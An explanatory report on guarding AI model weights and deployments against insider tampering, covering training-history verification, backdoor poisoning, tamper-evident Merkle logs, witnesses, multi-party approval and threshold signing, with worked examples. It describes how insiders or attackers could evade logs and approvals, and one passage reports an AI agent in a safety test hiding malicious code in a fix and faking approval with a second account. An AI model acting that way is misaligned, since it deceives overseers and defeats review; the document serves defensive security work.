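The tampering might not need many training steps. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. A single step of a large training run can process millions of words, so it could include all 250 documents. It is less certain that a model would learn a lasting backdoor from one step.

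The company can shrink this blind spot by recording a hash of the weights after every step. The hashes for the whole run would take up only 3.2 megabytes, although computing them takes time. If training is exactly repeatable, a checker can restart from a snapshot, rerun the next 1,000 steps and find the first step where the hashes differ. Otherwise, the hashes will differ even if nobody tampered with the run.

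### Proof of learning and the attacks on it

Jia and colleagues' proof of learning was the first well-known attempt to make it practical to check how a checkpoint was trained. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the settings, which examples were used at each step, and their hashes. To save computing time, a verifier repeats the training only for the intervals with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, on the theory that a forger would have to make suspiciously large changes. The verifier accepts the proof if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones.

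They designed this mainly for ownership disputes, where a thief has stolen a finished model and wants to fake its history for less than the cost of training it. Within months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described how to do this by inventing a series of intermediate weights, then crafting data that seems to lead from each to the next. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack depended on lax settings. In one experiment, the weights produced by repeating the training could differ from the saved ones by 10%. A verifier who checked shorter intervals with a tighter tolerance could stop the attack.

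Fang and colleagues, who included some of the original inventors, then found attacks that needed less computation and worked in a range of settings. Some exploited the tolerance for rounding noise. Another exploited the rule about large changes by making those steps genuine, so the verifier never checked the false ones. They suggested a tolerance that also accounts for the direction in which the weights move, which stopped every attack known at the time. But they concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how training works.

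Unlike the thief, an insider at the imaginary company has access to the real run and wants to hide a small part of it, so making forgery difficult does little to help.

### Checking which data went in

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the problem of trainers who lie about their data. Its method computes a random seed from the hashes of all the training examples, and the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one example changes the entire order, so the trainer can't choose a convenient false dataset afterwards. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) had also suggested making trainers commit to data and settings at the start.

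A second test relies on models doing unusually well on text they have just seen. If the trainer used a batch of examples between snapshots 7 and 8, the model's error on them should drop at snapshot 8 by more than its error on unseen text. The verifier can run this test on 1% of the examples, using about 1.3% of the compute of the original training. In experiments with a 124-million-weight model, the test detected histories that joined two separate runs and cases where a trainer had skipped even a small part of the declared data.

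It works much less well for hidden additions, because a verifier can't test the model on examples nobody has disclosed. Repeating the right training interval would reveal them, but Choi and colleagues say that someone who adds a modest amount of data in a few intervals would escape detection. They also say the method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors, the most important case here. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning either, because the model produces much of its own training data during training, so nobody can commit to that data in advance.

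*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) presented a faster scheme. After every step, the software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of vectors, hashes the much smaller result and adds this fingerprint to a signed chain. The fingerprint at the end of one step must match the fingerprint at the start of the next, which makes it hard to add an extra step undetected. Liu and Sharma also proved that an edit to only a few weights would almost certainly change the fingerprint. The software repeats about 1% of the steps to check that the declared data and training procedure produced the recorded change.

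On models with up to two billion weights, this method added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. It detected nearly all tampering with the data at levels that earlier research had found harmful, but those tests spread the tampering evenly over the run, and an insider might concentrate it in a few steps. If the software repeats each step with a probability of 1%, the chance of repeating at least one of *n* false steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1% for one false step, about 10% for ten and 95% for 300.

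Another weak point of the scheme is that the program that signs the chain runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma protect the program by obfuscation, which means scrambling the code so that it is hard to understand or change. They assume that the trainer can't copy or forge its behaviour, which would be a risky assumption about a skilled insider with months to study the program.

### Mathematical proofs and trusted hardware

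A trainer can avoid that assumption by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation followed the stated rules without revealing the private data or weights. Anyone can check the proof quickly, but producing it is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of adapter training on models with 3 to 13 billion weights takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At four minutes each, proving 1,000 steps would take nearly three days. This slowdown may be acceptable for an important fine-tuning run, but not for pretraining a model with a trillion weights.

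Other proofs don't go through every training step. Xia and colleagues describe one showing that a finished checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chose. The work required doesn't depend on the length of training. Like other tests of behaviour, this proof could miss a backdoor.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that proofs for the largest training runs are possible. In their design, the trainer commits to the data, code and starting weights, and publishes hashes of intermediate results during the run. An independent device records traffic between machines, which makes it harder to fake a run. An auditor then picks calculations at random, and the trainer must prove they were correct. The team estimates that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training, and that a working prototype would take about three years. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning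 or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each word, so it would exclude Kimi K2, a real model about the same size as the imaginary one.

Training inside trusted hardware is closer to practical use. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor designed to keep its memory and code out of reach of the machine's operator, and the hardware can sign a statement of which software it loaded. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) combines such hardware with public logs to record a model's history from training to deployment, and tests a prototype on two example pipelines. This makes it harder for an administrator to alter the job or its record, and takes far less computation than a mathematical proof. But the company has to trust the chip maker, and the hardware will still run a bad training script if someone submits one.

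As of late 2026, nobody has demonstrated a method that could verify the whole history of a trillion-weight model, but a company can check part of it. A second team can repeat the conversion and any short fine-tuning run in full, provided the company saves the model-generated examples from reinforcement learning. For pretraining, the company can rerun a few of the 100 intervals, though rerunning five would add 5% to the computing bill and give only a 5% chance of including a single altered interval. Someone outside the training team should draw those intervals at random after the team has handed in its records, so that nobody knows in advance which ones will be checked.

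## Keeping a change log that cannot be secretly rewritten

Submitting training records early helps only if nobody can rewrite them later. Anyone with the signing key and access to the storage could replace last month's provenance record with a false one and sign it, and the new version would pass every check. Provenance records also end with the finished checkpoint, so they don't cover what the company did with the model after that. A tamper-evident log addresses both weaknesses. Someone can still alter or delete an entry, but anyone who kept a summary of the log from before the change can detect it.

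### What each entry should hold

An entry should let a reviewer who wasn't there work out what changed and whether anyone agreed to it. For a new version of the imaginary model, it might look like this:

| Field | Example | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Production model, 4-bit copy | Find every other change to the same component |
| Old hash | 7c1e… | Check that it equals the new hash in the component's previous entry |
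| New hash | e90b… | Compare it with the files on the 200 machines, and find the provenance record |
| Who asked | An engineer, with a signature | Ask the engineer about it |
| Who approved | Two managers, each with a signature | Check that both had the authority to approve it |
| Tests | Names, scores and a hash of the full results | Run the tests again |
| Intended effect | Fewer wrong refusals of medical questions | Compare it with what the model now does |
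| Time | 3 June, 14:05 UTC | Compare it with the machines' own records |

As with the parent hashes in provenance records, a mismatch between one entry's new hash and the next entry's old hash reveals an unrecorded change. This comparison works only if the deployment software reads the old hash from the running machines, because a hash copied from the previous entry would always match.

New prompts, adapters and routing rules need entries too. A log that covered only weights would have missed both unauthorized changes to Grok's prompt.

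Ready-made signing logs don't hold the approvals, tests and reason for a change. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025), a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, explains that an entry in Sigstore's public log describes the signing, including which automated job started it and which code repository was involved. The company can put the missing details in a separate signed statement and log the statement's hash, but it then has to keep the statement too.

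### From a chain of hashes to a tree

The simplest design is a hash chain. Call the *n*th entry Xₙ and the summary of the log after *n* entries Cₙ. To add an entry, the log server joins it to the previous summary and hashes the two together:

Cₙ = H(Cₙ₋₁ ‖ Xₙ)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means putting one value after the other. Each 32-byte summary therefore depends on every entry so far. If an insider changes entry 3 of 8, the summaries from C₃ to C₈ change. But the insider can compute the new ones in a fraction of a second, so the chain is useful only if someone else has kept an old summary and compares it with the new version.

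Checking a chain is slow. To show that entry 3 is in the log, the company has to supply C₂ and everything that came after. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, report that this takes 800 megabytes for a randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million. Their own design, which arranges the hashes in a tree, needed 3 kilobytes. Slow checks also weaken security, because people put them off, and an insider who knows that nobody will check a summary can tamper with the entries it covers.

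### An eight-entry log worked by hand

Their design builds on the Merkle tree, the structure that Gan and Ghodsi used to hash weights on a GPU. For eight entries, the log server hashes each entry to get h1 to h8, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains:

```
                 root
              /        \
         h1234          h5678
         /   \          /   \
      h12     h34    h56     h78
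      / \     / \    / \     / \
    h1  h2  h3  h4  h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Here h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34) and so on. The root summarizes the whole log, and the company signs it.

Suppose an auditor has the root and wants proof that entry 3 is in the log. The company sends the entry and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor then does four calculations:

1. Hash entry 3 to get h3.
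2. Compute h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4).
3. Compute h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34).
4. Compute H(h1234 ‖ h5678) and compare it with the root.

If the last two values match, entry 3 is in the log at that position. To pass off a false entry, an insider would have to find different data with the same hash, which is infeasible with SHA-256. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, also requires one marker byte in front of an entry before hashing and a different one in front of a pair of hashes, so nobody can present a pair as an entry. The formulas above omit these bytes.

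Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. The proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in all. With a hash chain of that length, the proof would average about 17 megabytes. If the imaginary company also logged every time a machine loaded the weights, and all 200 machines restarted daily, it would add 73,000 entries a year and reach a million after about 14 years.

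### Proving that today's log extends yesterday's

After finding entry 3 in today's log, the auditor still needs a consistency proof, which connects an old root to a new one, to show that the other entries are unchanged.

Suppose the log had six entries yesterday, when the auditor saved its root, and has eight today. The company sends h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor checks that H(h1234 ‖ h56) equals the saved root, then computes h5678 = H(h56 ‖ h78) and checks that H(h1234 ‖ h5678) equals today's root. If both match, the company has added entries without changing the first six.

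If an insider had altered entry 3 overnight, h1234 would have changed. The old value of h1234 would not produce today's root, and the new value would not produce yesterday's, so no set of hashes could pass both comparisons. The proof for a log of 1,048,576 entries needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, by the limit that Laurie and colleagues give. The auditor has to store only the latest root and never needs to see the entries.

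### From newspaper notices to Sigstore

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes a way to prove when a document existed without trusting the service that dated it. The service issues numbered certificates, each containing the time, the client's number, the document's hash and a link to the previous certificate. It can't insert a backdated certificate later, because other clients already hold the ones that followed. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) replaces the chain with a tree and suggests printing the root in a newspaper, since libraries would keep copies. *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) reports that the company Surety has used the idea since 1995, publishing its current hash in the New York Times.

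Certificate Transparency applies such logs to the web. Browsers rely on certificate authorities to vouch that a website is genuine, and a wrongly issued certificate lets an impostor pose as the site. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they didn't request, though the logs don't prevent those certificates from being issued. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, works the same way for signatures on software and models, so a company can find a rogue insider's signature there only if it checks. Trail of Bits has therefore worked on a monitoring program that alerts owners when someone signs under their identity.

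### How an insider could still get around the log

Suppose one administrator runs both the log server and the only dashboard where the security team reads the log. The administrator can delete entry 7, recompute the tree, sign the new root and remove the old one from the dashboard. Every proof will then pass. Crosby and Wallach designed their log with malicious administrators in mind, but they still had to assume at least one honest auditor. Haber and Stornetta noted the same limit in 1991, writing that a dishonest service could still invent an entire chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious checker.

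*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests that systems using a company's log of checkpoints should keep the hashes they see and periodically check that the log still contains them. The 200 serving machines could easily do this, but anyone who administers them all could erase those copies too, so at least one copy of the root should be outside the company.

**Outside witnesses.** A witness is an organisation that keeps the latest root it has seen from a log. When the company sends a new root with a consistency proof, the witness checks the proof and co-signs the root. According to the specification *tlog cosignature*, the signature means that, at the stated time, this was the largest consistent version of the log the witness had seen. Witnessing takes so little work that some organisations do it free of charge.

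The newest entries have no such protection until a witness signs. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft for an internet standard, calculates this gap as the interval between signed summaries of the log plus the witness's delay. The draft calls these summaries "checkpoints", a word that elsewhere often means copies of a model. If the imaginary company sends a summary every hour and the witness takes a minute to sign it, an insider has up to 61 minutes to rewrite an entry. The draft also requires the company to declare its interval in advance, so that a missing summary serves as a warning.

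An insider who controls the log can keep two versions of it. Both start with the same six entries, but entry 7 approves a malicious model in one and records a harmless prompt change in the other. The insider shows the malicious version to the serving machines and the harmless one to the reviewers. Each version is a valid extension of the first six entries, so both pass the consistency check. Witnesses can prevent this, because an honest witness that has signed one version will not sign the other.

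*Building a Transparent Keyserver* requires signatures from two of three witnesses. Two conflicting histories would need four signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. If the machines accepted any 3 of 10, an insider could get three signatures for one history and three from different witnesses for the other. Valsorda's solution is to show reviewers signatures from at least 8 of the 10. Any eight witnesses must include at least one of any three, so a witness would again have to sign both histories.

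The witnesses also have to be independent of the company. Mih counts a witness run by the log's operator as just a copy of the log. Valsorda's example has this weakness because Valsorda's organisation, Geomys, runs both the log and one of the three witnesses. If Geomys were dishonest, it could sign both histories while each outside witness honestly signed the only one it had seen.

Independent witnesses may be hard to find. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 witness devices held by trusted custodians, but one team, Google's TrustFabric, operated that network. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned version of its log in late 2025 and promised to add witnesses "soon". A company that relies on this log should check whether its entries now carry witnesses' signatures.

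**Write-once storage.** Witnesses can show that somebody deleted entry 7, but they can't restore it because they never saw it. The company should therefore copy each entry to storage where nothing can be overwritten or deleted for a fixed period. Crosby and Wallach point out that such devices are secure only if they work correctly, while a log with proofs can be checked by calculation. The two methods complement each other, especially if different people administer the storage and the log. Write-once storage can't stop anyone from keeping a second history or writing a false entry.

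An insider could replace the weights without logging the change, and the log would still be consistent. Serving machines can guard against this by refusing to load weights that have no log entry. Before loading a model, each machine computes the hash of the weights, checks the proof that the log contains an entry with that hash, and checks that enough witnesses have signed the log's root.

Other systems already work this way. The download tool for the programming language Go checks such a proof for every package, as Valsorda explains. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a cloud service for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. In a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2024), Apple promised that its devices would send data only to servers that could prove they were running publicly listed software, and that it would record this software in an append-only log.

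A log outage doesn't have to stop the machines from restarting. According to Red Hat, when a model is signed through Sigstore, the signature file includes proof that the entry is in the log. The imaginary company could likewise store its own proofs beside the model, so that an outage would delay only new releases.

However, the proof doesn't show that an entry is the latest one, so it doesn't stop an insider from restoring a withdrawn model. The machines could find the current version by reading the whole log, which would be only 10 megabytes for 10,000 one-kilobyte entries. An insider who can alter the loading program can remove all these checks, unless the hardware can prove which program is running.

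**False entries.** An insider can log the true hash of a backdoored model, attach genuine test results and describe the intended effect as "fewer wrong refusals". The log will preserve this false description, and witnesses won't catch it because they never check the content of entries.

The company can make it harder to lie in the log by having its systems fill in most fields. The deployment software can read the hashes from the machines, the test system can sign its own results together with the model's hash, and the approvers can sign that same hash. Readers of the log then have to trust the engineer only about the change's intended effect.

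### Public or private

If the imaginary company published its whole log, outsiders could report suspicious entries. But competitors would learn how often it updates the model and what it is trying to fix, and a foreign intelligence service would get a list of the employees who can approve changes. The company also couldn't withdraw an entry later, because the log is designed to expose deletions.

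A company with trade secrets would do better to keep the entries private and send only the signed roots to witnesses. Bayer and colleagues suggested in 1992 that a company could chain its own accounting records and send the final summary to an outside service. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) describes a similar method for machine learning, which keeps the detailed logs private and puts the root on a blockchain. In Mih's design, outsiders learn only how many entries the log has and how often the company sends a summary. If the number of entries is also sensitive, the company can add dummy entries. For example, a log with exactly one entry every hour, real or dummy, would grow by 8,760 entries a year regardless of what the company released.

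The company can still disclose a single entry. A regulator who receives entry 3 with the hashes h4, h12 and h5678 can check it against the witnessed root without seeing the other seven entries.

Publishing a hash of each entry, or of each field, can let outsiders work out the contents by guessing. If the company has 500 employees and publishes the hash of an approver's name, anyone with a staff list can hash all 500 names and find the match. Valsorda faced the same problem with email addresses and replaced the ordinary hash with one that only the holder of a secret key can compute. A simpler fix for a change log is to add a long random number to each entry or field before hashing it, and reveal that number only to people who may see the contents. This also protects neighbouring entries, since the proof for entry 3 includes h4, the hash of entry 4.

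When a log is private, witnesses who see only its roots can't spot an unauthorized change. The company therefore needs someone who doesn't report to the log's administrators, such as an outside auditor bound to secrecy, to read the full log. Mih also warns that witnessed summaries don't prove that the company entered every change or that it has no other log.

Publishing the hash of each released model would help here by committing the company to a specific set of weights for each release. This carries little risk, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from a 32-byte hash. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, complains that outsiders currently can't confirm that the AI system an inspector tested is the one they are using. A published hash doesn't confirm this by itself, but outsiders could check later evidence against it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for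 large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that would let a provider commit to a model and then show that each reply came from it.

Companies can keep a private log by running Sigstore's log program themselves. Transparency.dev's *Tessera v1.0 is here* also describes a library for building logs on a company's own servers, with public or private witnesses. A developer that publishes its weights has less to keep secret and could record its releases in Sigstore's public log. It should still keep unreleased models out of that log, because the entries would show which repositories were producing them and when.

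## Requiring more than one person to approve a change

Multi-party authorization is a rule, enforced by software or cryptography, that two or more people must approve an action before it happens. It can stop a bad change that a log could expose only afterward. Security engineers also call the two-person version dual authorization or the two-person rule. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) compares it with vaults that open only when two people use two keys, and recommends it for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying advanced models.

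Requiring a second person's approval helps even if all employees are honest. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, which describes how the company controls what runs on its servers, points out that limiting what one employee can do alone works the same way whether that employee is malicious, has lost control of an account or was given access by mistake.

### From the request to the change

A company first has to decide which actions need approval. If the list is too short, an insider will use an action that isn't on it, and if it is too long, approvers will stop reading what they approve. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of a Google book on security, recommend sorting access by the damage it could do in the wrong hands. The imaginary company might end up with this list:

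| Action | Approvals needed from other people |
|---|---|
| Read the change log or see how busy the machines are | None |
| Stop serving the model | None, but an alert goes to several people |
| Change a system prompt, an adapter or a routing rule | One |
| Release new weights or change the conversion program | Two |
| Change the list of approvers, the approval rules or the signing keys | Two, one of them from another department |

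Changes to the approval system should also require more than one person's approval, because an insider who can make a friend an approver, or switch the rule off, can get around it for any other change.

The approver also has to be a different person from the requester, and a separate account doesn't guarantee that. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent with live internet access offered an open-source project a genuine bug fix with malicious code hidden inside. It then used a second account to make the change look approved, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A company can guard against this by giving each approver a physical security key in person and tying their account to it. An agent that works for an engineer should count as that engineer, so that neither can approve the other's requests.

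The software, not the requester, should pick the approver at random from everyone qualified to judge the change. It should do so only once the request is final. Otherwise, the requester could keep withdrawing and resubmitting the request until the software picked a friend.

An approver can check some changes more directly than others. For a system prompt, they can read the old and new text side by side. Nobody can read new weights that way, so the approver has to rely on the provenance record, the signed test results and a comparison of hashes. A careful approver will catch an engineer who skipped a step or submitted the wrong file, but will probably approve weights that contain a backdoor from poisoned training data.

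The request should also give a reason that software can check. Barrett and colleagues explain that Google staff attach a reference, such as a bug number or a customer's case number. When a support agent views a payment record, a program can then confirm that it belongs to the customer who opened the case. Free text would make such checks much harder to automate.

An approval should cover one exact hash, which the approver signs. If the approver agreed only to "the June release", the requester could alter a file between approval and deployment. The approval should also name the machines it applies to, because weights that are fine for an internal experiment may be unfit for customers.

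Finally, each approval should expire and work only once. Otherwise an insider could keep an approval and use it months later, after the company had found a weakness in that version. Google (2024) describes an arrangement in which staff have no standing access to sensitive parts of its production systems and request it when they need it. An approved request typically lasts less than a day.

### Enforcing the rule by policy or by software

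A company can tell its staff to get approval, build software that blocks changes without it, or split a signing key so that no one can use it alone.

| Method | What holds a single person back | Who can still get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A written instruction | Anyone whose account can make the change |
| Software | A program that acts only after an approval | Whoever administers the program, or can reach the machines another way |
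| Split key | Each person has only part of the signing key | Enough key holders acting together, or anyone who can change what the machines check |

None of the three is much use against an executive who can order the approvers to agree.

The changes to Grok's prompt in 2025 illustrate how weak a review process is when staff can get around it. In February, an employee altered the prompt without asking anyone, according to an xAI co-founder, so the company knew early in the year that one person could do this. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that it happened again on May 14. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* includes xAI's statement that the new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of the company's policies and values. xAI also promised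 additional checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, according to Bloomberg Law.

xAI disclosed neither who made the May change nor how, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the promised checks fit the problem. If the employee edited the live prompt directly, xAI needed to remove that permission. If a colleague approved the change without reading it, xAI needed better reviewers, and if the employee used an emergency procedure, xAI needed to tighten that procedure. Publishing Grok's prompts, as xAI promised, is useful but doesn't ensure that the running prompt matches the published one. A stronger fix would be for the serving program to reject any prompt whose hash a second person hasn't signed.

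Google enforces approval in software. Its staff mostly can't log in to production machines. They send commands to a program Google calls a safe proxy, which runs a limited set of commands for them. It runs harmless commands immediately, such as listing how much memory a service uses, and holds risky ones, such as deleting files, until another authorized person approves. A related system requires production software to be built from code that a colleague has reviewed and to be traceable to that code. The imaginary company's equivalent would be a loading program that accepts only checkpoints with the required approvals.

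The approval software then becomes a target itself. Google lists as a drawback of its design that an attacker could take over the proxy. To limit the damage, the proxy acts with the permissions of the person making the request instead of having broad permissions of its own. *Multi-party approval with JIT Access 1.2* (2023) describes another precaution, used in an application that grants access on request. If Alice wants access, Bob gets an email with a link to a page that shows what she wants and why, and she gets an email once he agrees. The developers avoided keeping pending requests in a database, partly because someone who broke into it might be able to grant themselves privileges.

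### Splitting the signing key

Even well-designed approval software has administrators who can disable it. The imaginary company can depend on them less by dividing the power to sign a release, so that no one person has the release key. If the 200 machines load only weights with a valid signature from that key, an administrator who disables the approval software still can't release a model.

The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point doesn't. Let the secret key be 7. The company picks a random slope, here 3, which gives the line

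f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 17)

"Modulo 17" means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The secret is the value at x = 0, and each of three people gets the value at another point as their share:

- Person 1 gets f(1) = 10.
- Person 2 gets f(2) = 13.
- Person 3 gets f(3) = 16.

Any two of them can recover the secret. Persons 1 and 2 see that the line rises by 13 − 10 = 3 per step, so the secret, one step before 10, is 7. Persons 1 and 3 see a rise of 6 over two steps, which also gives a slope of 3 and a secret of 7.

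One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. Person 1 knows that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. A secret of 5 with a slope of 5 fits that, but so does a secret of 12 with a slope of 15, because 12 + 15 = 27, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets goes with exactly one slope, so all of them remain equally likely. If the scheme used ordinary positive numbers without remainders, Person 1 could tell from a share of 10 that the secret was smaller than 10.

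Real keys work the same way, with numbers of up to 78 digits. To require three people, the company would use a curve with an x² term, because it takes three points to determine such a curve.

The scheme is vulnerable when two people combine their shares to sign something, because the complete key is then in the memory of one machine. Anyone who controls that machine can copy the key and sign models alone until the company discovers the theft and replaces the key.

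Joint signing, which cryptographers call threshold signing, avoids this because nobody ever puts the key back together. Each person uses their share to compute part of a signature, and a program combines the parts. The small numbers above are enough to show the principle. Persons 1 and 2 could compute the secret as 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. Suppose that a signature were simply the secret multiplied by the file's hash, and that the hash were 5. With the whole key, the signature would be 7 × 5 = 35, which leaves a remainder of 1. Working separately:

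1. Person 1 computes 2 × 10 × 5 = 100, which leaves 15.
2. Person 2 computes −13 × 5 = −65, which equals 3 modulo 17, since −65 + 68 = 3.
3. The program adds 15 and 3 to get 18, which leaves 1.

The signature is the same, and the number 7 never appeared on any machine. This toy version would be useless for real signing because anyone could divide the signature by the hash to get the key. Real schemes use random numbers and calculations that nobody can feasibly reverse.

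The machines can check a joint signature like any other, with one public key. The three people should create the key jointly, because a machine that generated the whole key and then split it could keep a copy. Each signer should also compute the model's hash on their own machine. If both signers read the hash from the same screen, whoever controls that screen can get them to sign the wrong model.

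A 2-of-3 key still works if one share is lost, but any two holders can conspire to sign an unauthorized change. With a 3-of-5 key, three holders would have to conspire and two shares can be lost, but every release needs three people to sign. With either key, the finished signature usually doesn't show who took part, so the log must still include each approver's own signature.

The company could instead give each approver an ordinary key and have the machines require valid signatures from two people on a list of approvers. This is simpler and shows who approved each change, but all 200 machines need a protected copy of the list, and the company must update every copy when the list changes. This may well be the better choice for a small group of approvers.

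### The odds of getting a bad change through

How much a second person helps depends on who chooses that person and how carefully they review the change. The figures below use invented assumptions. A malicious engineer at an imaginary company needs one of 49 colleagues to approve a change, and one of the 49 is an accomplice. The other 48 are honest, but they approve 30% of bad requests because they are busy or the change looks harmless.

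With one approver drawn at random, the chance of success is

1/49 + 48/49 × 0.30 = 0.31

With two different approvers who decide independently, the engineer succeeds if both are honest and miss the problem, or if one is the accomplice and the other misses it:

47/49 × 0.30² + 2/49 × 0.30 = 0.10

The same reasoning gives the odds for other arrangements:

| Who approves | Chance that the bad change passes |
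|---|---|
| One colleague, chosen by the requester | 100% |
| One colleague, drawn at random | 31% |
| Two colleagues, chosen by the requester | 30% |
| Two colleagues, drawn at random and deciding independently | 10% |
| Two colleagues, drawn at random, but the second relaxes after seeing the first approval and misses 60% | 19% |

Choosing approvers at random makes an accomplice almost useless to the engineer. Even without an accomplice, one random approver would pass the change 30% of the time, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from honest approvers who don't look closely. If they missed 15% of bad requests instead of 30%, the engineer's chance of getting the change approved would fall to 17% with one random approver and 3% with two. The last row of the table is a reason to hide the first approver's decision until the second has decided.

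The engineer may also try more than once. In five attempts, each with a new draw, the engineer would succeed at least once 85% of the time against one approver and 40% of the time against two. Someone should therefore ask what the requester was trying to do when a request is rejected.

The 30% figure matters most, and few companies will know their own. A company could measure it by planting harmless test requests with a deliberate fault, such as a hash that doesn't match the provenance record. If approvers passed 15 out of 50, the true rate would probably lie between about 19% and 44%. That range is wide, but the test would still show whether approvers were reading the requests.

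### What Anthropic, Google and the standards require

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the company introduced for its more capable models. To access the weights, an employee has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access ends automatically after a limited period. According to a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still required a second employee's approval for access to weights and other sensitive resources, though the company redacted part of the description. Its August report again listed the control among ten, as ai.rud.is noted, but redacted caveats on six without identifying which, so readers can't tell whether this control has exceptions.

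Anthropic presents two-party access mainly as a protection against theft. Separate rules cover changes to the code repositories that contain weights and security systems. Some changes need additional reviewers, every saved change needs a cryptographic signature, and designated teams are responsible for the most important files. In 2025 the company was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways of bypassing them.

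Anthropic places "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of these protections. It defines them as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. Those who can request temporary access are the people who use the approval system. Needing a colleague's agreement presumably makes sabotage harder for them too, but Anthropic makes no claim about how much harder.

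Google's controls cover its production systems in general. A request for access to a sufficiently sensitive service needs another person's approval and a reference to an ongoing emergency. Google grants access to the most critical services, such as those that manage identities, so rarely that a security team checks each grant afterwards. Google concedes that some early-stage work and experiments have to run without its code-review system, which would slow them down too much. An AI company runs many such experiments, so it needs to make sure that nothing from them can reach customers without going through the full procedure.

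NIST SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls, also includes dual authorization. This control requires two authorized people to approve certain commands or other actions, and each organisation decides which ones. NIST suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion, which serves the same purpose as a random draw. It also tells organisations to consider the risk of waiting for a second person when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response.

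*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for protecting AI systems from the most capable state attackers, builds on dual authorization. It calls for the control above all for operations on an organization's most sensitive models and the keys that protect them. At least one of the people who authorize an operation on weights must be a custodian, someone who has passed the draft's strictest level of vetting. The organization may enforce the rule with split keys or approval software. Two authorized people must also be present at all times in the areas where such models run. Thiergart and colleagues consider dual authorization particularly important because private companies can't vet their staff well enough to rule out a sophisticated spy.

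Both documents largely let the organisation decide which actions need approval, so a company could comply without covering changes to its system prompts. Requiring a custodian also reduces the benefit of random assignment, because a requester can easily learn who the few custodians are and target them. Requiring one custodian and one randomly drawn approver would give the company some of the benefit of each.

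### Emergencies

Companies usually keep an emergency bypass, a procedure that lets someone skip normal approval when waiting would cause harm. For example, a model might start giving customers dangerous advice at night, when the approver may be asleep. Barrett and colleagues call this "breakglass", after the pane of glass that covers some fire alarms. The bypass also makes the ordinary rules easier to introduce, because engineers who resist losing direct access to production systems object less if they can get it back in a crisis.

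Google has since narrowed the bypass for its most critical services, where even emergency access needs another person's approval. The one exception is a lockout, when normal access has failed. Google creates the keys for lockouts in a separate audited process, stores them offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records everything anyone does with them.

The company is better off limiting what the bypass can do than relying on recordings of its use. Someone with an open session on a machine can run almost anything, and Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many tools that record such sessions. Even a complete recording may be hard to follow.

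That should be feasible for AI models, because few emergencies require new weights. Whenever approvers accept a release, they can also approve a fallback, made up of the hash of an earlier version and a system prompt. One person on night duty could then stop the model or load the fallback, but could not load anything else alone. A repair that needs a new system prompt or new weights would have to wait for a second person, so the company would need approvers on call at all hours.

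An insider may also cause an emergency as an excuse to bypass approval, for instance by crashing the current version to bring back an older one with a known weakness. Each use of the bypass should therefore immediately alert people outside the insider's team, and someone should confirm within hours that the reason was genuine.

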